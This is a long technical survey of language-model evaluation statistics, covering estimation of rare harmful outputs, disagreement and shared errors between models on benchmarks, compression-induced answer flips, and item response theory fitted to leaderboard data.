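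Wu and Hilton report the mean squared error of the logarithm of each estimate. Converted into typical factors, the errors are:

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

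Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of 4 or 5. Importance sampling did better in these tests, but it must find inputs that cause the output, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the model's output as random.

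These errors also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a developer would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

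Their own method, like Wang-Landau sampling, approaches a rare output through intermediate levels. If each of nine successive levels keeps a tenth of the cases from the one before, the last has a probability of one in a billion, but each step is easy to measure because it involves a probability of only one in ten. The walk moves through the model's internal activations rather than through text, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes those activations.

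The ranking of the methods depended on how Parulekar and Liu scored the errors. Their method beat quadratic logit decomposition on all three models by squared error of the logarithm, which counts overestimates and underestimates about equally. It lost on Wu and Hilton's main measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, which is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives 1.4, so this measure favors methods that overestimate.

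### Equal averages and different worst cases

Chatbots usually choose their tokens at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. Suppose model A fails with probability 1 in 10,000 on every query, while model B always fails on 1 query in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.01%, but on its worst query B fails 100% of the time and A only 0.01%. If testers repeat each query 10,000 times, A will fail at least once on about 63% of queries and B on only 0.01% of them. B is more dangerous if an attacker knows a query that makes it fail, while A is more dangerous if many people keep retrying different queries.

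In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models with 313 harmful requests. For each request, they took the single answer made up of the most probable tokens, then drew 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
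| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same failure rate on single answers, but their rates were 10 points apart after repeated sampling. Phi-4 differed from them by only about two requests on single answers, but by 37 to 47 points after repeated sampling.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. Its false-alarm rate on Olmo-3-7B must have been lower, or the figure could not be as low as 17.9%, but false alarms may account for part of the totals.

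### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to predict the worst query in a much larger one. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

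−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

and estimates C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the small set. Suppose that the level is 0.0001 for one query in 100 and 0.01 for one in 1,000. Then −ln Q has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, Q will be 0.1 for one query in 10,000 and about 0.32 for one in 100,000. The form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

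Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have missed by an average of at least about 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

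Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives. They also assumed that later queries come from the same source as the test queries.

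Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, which Angell and colleagues reduce with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but the method requires access to the model's weights.

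Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Forecasts from 30% of the reworded requests closely matched the risk in the other 70%. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both parts, which makes this an easier test than predicting the risk from requests on new subjects.

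## Language models with equal benchmark scores and different answers

Someone choosing a language model for everyday work is likely to look at benchmark scores, but models with similar scores often give different answers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, measured how often this happens, using models' published answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, most of them with ten options. The version of GPQA they used has 448 science questions with four options each. The table gives the range of disagreement rates between pairs of models.

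| Pairs of models | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Pairs with similar accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Both models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

Yang and Wang overstate the difference between two models with the same score of 70% when they conclude that the models systematically succeed on different questions. Two models also disagree when they give different wrong answers. Suppose two models with 70% accuracy disagree on 16% of questions. Out of 100 questions, each can be right on at most 8 that the other gets wrong, so they share at least 62 of their 70 right answers. If they disagree on 38%, they share at least 51.

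### Effects on research that uses models to label text

Even a small difference in errors can matter to researchers who use language models to label documents and then analyze the labels. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated safety study of a new antibiotic. An annotator reads the notes of 10,000 patients and records who had an adverse reaction. The true probability P of a reaction follows

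log(P/(1 − P)) = −1 + X₁ + X₂,

where X₁ is 1 for patients on the new drug and 0 for those on an older one, and X₂ is a normally distributed measure of time in hospital. The true effect of the new drug is therefore 1.0 on this scale.

Annotator A mislabels a random 15% of patients. Annotator B misses 25% of the reactions among patients on the new drug and 1% among the others. For Annotator C, these rates are 3% and 30%. The reaction rates in the table follow from the formula and these error rates.

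| | Accuracy | Reactions recorded, new drug | Reactions recorded, old drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | | 50.0% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
| Annotator A | 85.0% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 0.62 |
| Annotator B | 93.6% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0.37 |
| Annotator C | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21.2% | 1.43 |

B and C are almost equally accurate, but B makes the new drug look much safer than it is and C makes it look more dangerous. A makes over twice as many errors as either and still comes closest to the truth, because its errors do not depend on the drug. (C's error rates imply an accuracy of about 94.7%, slightly above the reported figure.)

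Yang and Wang chose these error rates, so the simulation shows only that such biases are possible. They then looked for such biases in two published studies. The first was a trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 first- and second-grade students in the United States. Human graders had scored the students' essays, and based on those scores, the lessons had an estimated effect of 0.44 on social studies writing. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays. The estimated effect was positive and statistically significant with all eight models, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

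Random scoring errors could explain part of the shortfall. If each effect is measured in standard deviations of that grader's scores, random noise shrinks it in proportion to the grader's correlation with the human scores. Gemma's correlation was 0.65, which would reduce an effect of 0.44 to about 0.29. But noise does not explain the order of the models, because GPT-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, and still gave a smaller effect than Gemma.

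The second study examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Using crowdworkers' labels, the original researchers found a difference of about 0.24 in the probability of mentioning officials. Labels from two versions of GPT-oss also produced a positive difference, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B produced a negative one. Annotators disagreed with one another on 29% to 66% of the news fragments.

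These results show that the choice of model can change a study's conclusion. They are weaker evidence about models with equal benchmark scores, because the eight models ranged from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and were not matched on accuracy. Yang and Wang recommend choosing the model in advance where possible, repeating the analysis with several others, and using human labels on a subset to correct systematic errors.

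### How much disagreement is a lot

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the models are. One solution, which Klabunde and colleagues describe in their survey, is to place the rate d between the lowest and highest values that the error rates e₁ and e₂ allow:

(d − |e₁ − e₂|) / (min(e₁ + e₂, 1) − |e₁ − e₂|).

Two models with 70% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60% of questions. Dividing the disagreement rate by this 60% maximum gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which 16% becomes 0.27 and 38% becomes 0.63.

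The normalized rate still does not show how often unrelated models would disagree. Suppose two models with 70% accuracy make independent errors on questions with ten options, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong options. They are both right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3/9 = 1%, so they disagree on the remaining 50%. Under the same assumptions, they would disagree on 62% of questions at 60% accuracy and 36% at 80% accuracy.

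The better models on MMLU-Pro disagree on 16% to 38% of questions, so at around 70% accuracy they differ often but less than independence predicts. Several measures express this comparison as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount of agreement expected by chance. The measures differ mainly in how they calculate the expected agreement.

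**Cohen's kappa** calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each model gives each label. If s_c and t_c are the shares of the two models' answers with label c, the expected agreement is Σ_c s_c·t_c. This suits labels with a fixed meaning. For example, if two annotators each mark half of the news fragments as mentioning officials, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they then disagree on 50%, as Gemma-3-27B and GPT-oss-120B did, their kappa is 0.

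Kappa is misleading for multiple-choice tests because the option letters are arbitrary. If a test has ten options and both models use each letter equally often, the expected agreement is 10%, however accurate the models are. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would then get a kappa of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44, which wrongly suggests that they are similar.

**Error consistency**, a measure from research on image classifiers, corrects for accuracy but considers only whether each answer is right, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

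**CAPA**, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, avoids both problems. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define it with

- observed agreement = the average over questions of Σ_i p₁(i)·p₂(i),
- expected agreement = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · (the average over questions of 1/(k − 1)).

Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1. In that case, two models with 70% accuracy on ten-option questions have a CAPA of 0 if they disagree on 50% of the questions, 0.24 if they disagree on 38%, and 0.68 if they disagree on 16%.

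When CAPA is computed from full probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives its preferred options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives the same options 0.7 and 0.6. The preferred option is correct on one of the two questions. The models choose the same answer both times, but their CAPA is only 0.21. By the same formula, the first model would score only 0.49 when compared with itself.

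### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged the CAPA between each model and the models in its group from other developers. The average rose with accuracy on both tests, and on MMLU-Pro it rose in all 14 subjects. The trend also appeared when they used only the models' final answers, so greater confidence alone does not explain it.

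The trend was steeper for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one comparison of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Falcon3's CAPA with Llama 3.1 rose from 0.04 before this fine-tuning to 0.17 after it, and its CAPA with Mistral rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for fine-tuning.

This finding is compatible with the high disagreement rates that Yang and Wang report. Suppose two models with 50% accuracy disagree on 65% of ten-option questions, while two models with 70% accuracy disagree on 30%. Independent models with the same accuracies would disagree on 72% and 50%, so CAPA is 0.10 for the weaker pair and 0.40 for the stronger pair. The stronger models still disagree on almost a third of the questions, but they are much further from independence.

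A simpler measure shows the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two answers matched. Among 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, wrong answers on MMLU-Pro matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on a four-option test, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company and, on the Hugging Face data, for models with the same design.

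The size of the effect may depend on how evaluators collect the answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) studied 37 models using answers that the creators of MMLU-Pro had published. Every pair shared more wrong answers than chance predicts, with a median excess of 13 standard deviations. The median pair had about 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, so giving the same wrong answer on about 19% of them, instead of the 13% expected by chance, is enough to produce that excess. The Hugging Face leaderboard compares the probabilities of the options directly, so a shared tendency to favour certain letters could have raised its figure.

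Some shared mistakes come from errors in the test. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option. Six of these questions had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option.

Faulty answer keys can make better models look more alike even if their real mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the official answer is wrong on 5% of ten-option questions, and two equally able models make independent errors. If each model truly answers half of the questions correctly, the faulty keys raise their CAPA from 0 to about 0.03. If each truly answers 90% correctly, CAPA rises to about 0.29, because many of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the stronger models in the study by Goel and colleagues, scored 51% on a selection of MMLU-Pro questions, so faulty keys probably explain little of the trend in that study.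 The problem would be more serious for current models, which score much higher.

Models also share errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering any question correctly in one half of a test and a 45% chance in the other half. Their average accuracy is 70%. Even if their errors on each question are independent, they disagree on 43% of questions instead of 50%, and their CAPA is 0.14. To check for this effect, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for the trend.

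Shared errors limit the benefit of taking a majority vote among several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave weaker models as much weight as the best one, which would have lowered the vote's score even without shared errors.

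### One model compared with itself

Independence is an unrealistic standard for language models, since they are trained on similar text and tested on the same difficult questions. Another baseline for judging the differences between models is how much one model's answers change when its developer or user changes something that should not matter.

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which reduces the memory it needs. This is called quantization. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the originals and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the main comparison of six methods on seven tests, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The models were mostly versions of Llama 2 and Yi, which are now old.

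Gains and losses nearly cancel out, even though a right answer can change to any of several wrong ones and a wrong answer must change to the one right option to count as a gain. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin between the probabilities of a model's two most likely options. On MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small changes in the probabilities therefore change wrong answers more often. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

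For example, suppose a model with 60% accuracy has these rates of change, and 40% of the wrong answers that change become right. Then 3.0% of all answers go from right to wrong, and 2.1% go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 5.1% of the answers flip.

Harder tests usually produced more flips. The same 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, depending on the model, and 3% to 6% on an easier test of common sense. Some newer compressed models change fewer answers. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that a 4-bit model for answering questions about pictures changed 265 of 9,000 answers, or 2.9%.

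*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured how often the most probable next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered versions of language models. The rate of these flips was close to the total variation distance between the original and altered probabilities. The median ratio of the two was 1.05, and 95% of the versions had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average distance is 0.05, a developer can therefore expect about 5% of the top choices to change. The relationship did not hold for two new models on computer code.

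Translating a question can also change a model's answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) put 433 engineering questions, each in a Persian and an English version, to four models: Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model's accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between the languages. But depending on the model, it answered 13.6% to 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language, and chose different options in the two languages on 16.6% to 25.2%.

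The table compares these changes with the differences between models. The MMLU figures include an estimate of changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues do not count as flips.

| Comparison | Questions | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model before and after 4-bit compression | MMLU | about 11–23% |
| One model in Persian and English | Doctoral entrance exams | 17–25% |
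| Two models above 60% accuracy | MMLU-Pro | 16–38% |
| Two models above 60% accuracy | GPQA | 17–32% |

This comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but the most similar pairs of models disagree no more than one model disagrees with itself on a compressed or translated version of the same test. The least similar pairs clearly disagree more.

### Whether fixed settings rule out noise

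Yang and Wang argue that the disagreement on the benchmarks is not random noise, because the evaluators used fixed prompts and deterministic decoding, in which a model always chooses the most probable next token. These settings rule out random sampling as a cause of the disagreement, but they do not show that each answer reflects a lasting difference between the models.

If one model gives the first option of a two-option question a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, they will disagree every time with deterministic decoding. However, slightly rewording the question or retraining with a new random seed could reverse either answer.

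Deterministic decoding does not always make outputs repeatable. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that some of two models' decisions changed when they changed the software, restarted it or grouped the inputs differently. They therefore count only the flips beyond this level as effects of compression. In their own two re-analyses, Yang and Wang used deterministic decoding and also changed a software setting to make the results reproducible. They took their benchmark answers from other people's evaluations.

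Some wrong answers are very stable. Bradley asked GPT-4o each of nine reading questions 1,200 times, without the passage needed to answer it and with the options in random order. On three questions, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Neither random sampling nor the order of the options explains these errors.

The exam study compares the models with one another and compares each model's answers across two languages. Its counts of right and wrong answers give an error consistency of 0.52 to 0.60 between a model's Persian and English answers. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad report a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa, of 0.47 across the four models. The models were therefore only slightly less consistent with one another than each was with itself in another language.

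Translation probably did not alter the questions enough to explain most of these changes, since only 5 of the 433 questions changed in the same direction for at least three models. But Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad ran each test only once, through a web service that did not let them control the decoding and may have let the models search the web. Some of the inconsistency could come from random sampling or different search results.

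A better test would ask each model the same question in many equivalent ways. Let a_i and b_i be the shares of wordings for which models A and B choose option i. With wordings chosen at random, the models disagree with probability 1 − Σ a_i·b_i. Model A disagrees with itself with probability 1 − Σ a_i², and likewise for B. Subtracting the average of these two self-disagreement rates from the disagreement between the models leaves

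½ · Σ (a_i − b_i)²,

which is zero if both models choose each option equally often. If A chooses the first of two options for 60% of wordings and B does so for 40%, they disagree 52% of the time. Each also disagrees with itself 48% of the time, so only 4 points of the disagreement come from a difference between the models. An evaluation with one fixed prompt cannot separate the two.

The re-analysis of Russian television gives better evidence of systematic differences than the benchmark comparison does. Labelling errors that are unrelated to whether the news is good or bad pull the estimated effect toward zero, but they should not reverse it. If the negative estimates are too far below zero to be sampling error, the models that produced them must have treated good and bad news differently from the human annotators.

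### Open-ended answers

All these measures are easy to apply when a model must choose one of a few options, but most people use language models to write text. Two models almost never write exactly the same paragraph, so comparing the words would give a disagreement rate near 100%. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes between wrong answers partly because small differences in wording would count as flips on open-ended tests.

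If a task has a short final answer, an evaluator can compare just the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Dutta and colleagues found that 12% to 30% of answers flipped after compression, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. A math solution takes many steps, and one changed token can affect everything after it. Goel and colleagues suggest a version of CAPA for short final answers. The observed agreement is the share of answers that match. The expected agreement is the product of the two models' accuracies, because so many wrong answers are possible that independent models would almost never give the same one.

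Longer answers require a way to compare meanings. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of shortened prompts and responses, uses a classifier to check whether each of two texts implies the other. By this test, the meaning often changed while task accuracy stayed the same or improved. A strict test of this kind treats "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" as different, because the first does not imply the second. This is the right result if the added detail matters to the reader, but not if the reader only wanted the name of the capital.

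The measured rate of disagreement also depends on the length of the answers. If two models each write a report with 20 claims, and each pair of corresponding claims has an independent 2% chance of conflicting, the reports have a 33% chance of conflicting on at least one claim. An evaluator could therefore report 2% or 33% disagreement for the same two models, depending on whether they count claims or whole reports.

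Evaluators often use another language model to judge open-ended answers, but shared errors can bias the judge's scores. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%). Across the nine judges, the scores they gave had an average correlation of 0.84 with the CAPA similarity between the judge and the model it was judging. After correcting for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

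Two models can have similar internal activations and still give different answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured the similarity of models' activations on reasoning problems, on a scale where 1 is the highest. The average similarity was 0.906 when two models gave the same answer and 0.951 when they gave different ones.

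## A map of 1,348 models and the case for one number

Comparing 1,348 models two at a time is impractical because they make 907,878 pairs, each with its own disagreement rate. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, instead describes the whole table of right and wrong answers with a few numbers for each model and each item. Its simplest form assumes that one number per model is enough, so fitting it to real results tests that assumption.

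### Ability, easiness and distance

The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each language model m an ability θ_m and each item i an easiness β_i. If p is the probability that the model gets the item right, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ_m + β_i.

The left side, the log-odds, is 0 when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with an easiness of 0 and a 50% chance of correctly answering a harder item with an easiness of −1. If this formula is right, a total score leaves out nothing important about a model. Two models with the same number of right answers on the same test get the same estimated ability, whichever items they got right.

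Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* measured this for 66 models on MMLU by correlating the results on each item with the models' scores on the rest of the test. The correlation was 0.84 for one item and near zero or negative for others. The two-parameter model allows for such differences by giving each item a discrimination a_i, which must be positive:

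ln(p/(1 − p)) = a_i(θ_m + β_i).

The order of items from easiest to hardest can now differ between models. For example, suppose one item has a discrimination of 2 and an easiness of 0, and another has a discrimination of 0.5 and an easiness of 1. A model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance on the first and 62% on the second, while a model with an ability of 2 has 98% and 82%. The second item is easier than the first for the weaker model but harder for the stronger one, which still has the better chance on both.

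Under either formula, a higher θ raises p on every item, so if model A has a better chance than model B of answering one item correctly, it has a better chance on all of them. These are only probabilities, so B may still happen to get some items right that A gets wrong.

*Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (Jeon, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented exam that shows what both formulas miss. Two students get all three algebra questions right and all three geometry questions wrong, and two other students do the reverse. All four score 3 out of 6, and the two kinds of question are equally hard on average. The Rasch model therefore gives every student a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

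Jeon and colleagues' alternative, the latent space item response model, places students and questions on a map and subtracts the distance between them. For language models, the formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖,

where z_m and w_i are the positions of the model and the item, and the bars stand for the straight-line distance between them. Suppose two models both have an ability of 1, and two items both have an easiness of 0. Model A is 0.5 from the first item and 2 from the second, and model B is the other way round. At a distance of 0.5, the log-odds are 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a 62% chance. At a distance of 2, they are −1, which gives 27%.

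| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 27% | 44.5% |
| Model B | 27% | 62% | 44.5% |

Jeon and colleagues considered multiplying the coordinates instead of subtracting a distance, but that makes the map harder to read. The product is zero for any two points that lie at right angles to each other from the centre, whether they are 0.01 or 141 apart.

They also simulated 200 students answering 14 questions to check whether the map shows clusters where none exist. When the answers followed the Rasch model, all the points gathered near the centre. When the simulation linked half of the students to half of the questions, and the other students to the other questions, the points separated into two groups.

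### Equal totals on BIG-Bench Hard

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits this kind of map to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. The models' results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The models are now old, and many are versions of Llama 3 or Mistral 7B.

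Two versions of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, got 3,743 and 3,736 items right. OpenBuddy did better at putting adjectives in the right order, and Smaug did better at logical deduction with three objects. Under both the Rasch model and the two-parameter model, such a reversal can happen only by chance.

In another pair, a fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini, a small model, got 3,253 items right, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B got 3,239. Exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 items, fewer than the roughly 2,830 expected if all the items were equally hard and the models' errors were independent. The gaps on single tasks are better evidence that the models really differ. Phi scored 92.0% on adjective order and DeepSeek 56.0%, while on geometric shapes Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. Each task has 250 items, so the sampling error of these gaps is only about 4 points.

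### Items that share a correct answer

Luo and colleagues found that many of the differences depend on which answer is correct, rather than on one model being better at language and the other at geometry. For example, the items of the Navigation task form two separate clusters on the map, one of 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and one of 105 items whose correct answer is "Yes".

Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, shows how such clusters arise:

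| Model | Right when the answer is "Yes" | Right when the answer is "No" | Score on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51.2% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 91.6% |

BgGPT's results match those of a model that always answers "Yes", and Hebrew-Gemma's match those of one that always answers "No". Luo and colleagues could not confirm this because the records contain only whether each answer was right, but there are few other explanations for such results on a yes-or-no question. The two models are far apart on this task, though neither shows any ability to do it.

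To measure the clustering, Luo and colleagues took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They rescaled the count so that 0 is the level expected after shuffling the answers and 1 means that all the neighbours match. The result was 0.96 for "Yes" and "No" items and 0.89 for "True" and "False" items, but only 0.37 for items whose answer is a letter. The correct answer therefore accounts for much less of the map among letter items, which make up 71% of the test.

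Models with similar scores can still differ on multiple-choice items, depending on which letter is correct. Two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 right out of 250 items about humorous misspellings of names. One led by about 30 points when the correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 points when it was C.

The scoring method also affects the map. An evaluator can compare the probabilities a model gives to the option letters or to the full text of the options. In a separate experiment with 2,399 items from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues gave models the same prompts and changed only the scoring method. Scoring the letters instead of the full texts raised the clustering measure by 0.06 with 17 models, and by 0.09 when they added a very small model that scored near chance. A preference for particular letters may not be the whole cause, because the full texts are also longer,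 which affects their probabilities.

In a further check, Luo and colleagues reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order. The models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, which suggests that most choices do not follow the letter. Because the order stayed the same, some of the repeated choices of an option could reflect a preference for its position in the list.

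### Removing the answer effect

To separate these preferences from other differences, Luo and colleagues added a term δ_{m,c} for each model m and each correct answer c:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖ + δ_{m,c}.

There are 41 possible correct answers, including "Yes", "No", letters and 17 numbers. With these terms in the formula, the clustering of "Yes" and "No" items on the new map fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the terms could also vary by task.

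Luo and colleagues then ranked the 1,348 models with and without their average answer terms. Phi and DeepSeek had differed by only 14 right answers, but removing the terms moved Phi from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

These jumps depend on where zero is set for the answer terms. That choice is a convention, because adding 1 to all of a model's terms and subtracting 1 from its ability leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Luo and colleagues made each model's 41 terms add up to zero. Removing the terms therefore changes that part of the score from weighting every item equally to weighting every answer equally. The 17 numbers then get 41% of the weight, although they all come from one counting task with 4% of the items. DeepSeek scored 61.2% on that task and Phi 39.2%, so the change favours DeepSeek. If Luo and colleagues had made the terms add up to zero over the items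 instead, removing them would have changed no ranks.

Other reasonable choices also give different results. When the answer terms could differ by task, the adjusted ranks were 615th for Phi and 229th for DeepSeek. The adjustment also did not reproduce the effect of a different scoring method. Among the 17 models in the separate experiment, the ranking from letter scoring correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from text scoring before the adjustment, and at only 0.88 after it. Luo and colleagues conclude that preferring one ranking requires a stated purpose, such as performance under the method that users will encounter.

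The held-out prediction test avoids these problems because it measures only how well the formula predicts answers. For 100 of the models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the answers, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this ten times. The comparison formula already gave each model a separate term for each of 107 combinations of task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the average log loss on the hidden answers from 0.3538 to 0.3320, so the typical probability given to the actual result rose from 70.2% to 71.7%.

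The improvement is small, but it appeared in all ten repetitions. Models therefore differ in ways that neither the task nor the correct answer accounts for. The hidden answers came from models and items already in the fit, so the test provides no evidence about new models or items. The remaining differences could also come from the wording or length of the items rather than from skills.

Other benchmarks have the same ambiguity. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes a simple deduction test in which models work out which animal another animal fears. A statistical analysis grouped the items into clusters, with all 240 items whose answer was "sheep" in one and 326 of the 332 whose answer was "wolf" in another. Some models may have relied on an expectation that animals fear wolves instead of deducing the answer.

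The same kind of analysis gave a more encouraging result on MMLU-Pro, where the four main dimensions seemed to correspond to kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts, rather than to school subjects. GPT-5 proposed these names after reading 100 items from each dimension, so they are only suggestions. However, scores on the calculation items correlated with scores on two outside tests of science and mathematics, as one would expect if that name fits. A claim that two models differ in a skill needs this kind of support, because a cluster on a map could have many other causes.

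### Predicting one benchmark from others

Even the large adjustment to Luo and colleagues' ranking left most of the order intact. The rankings with and without the answer terms correlated at 0.93 across all 1,348 models, and the median model moved 61 places. Studies of whole benchmarks find even more regularity.

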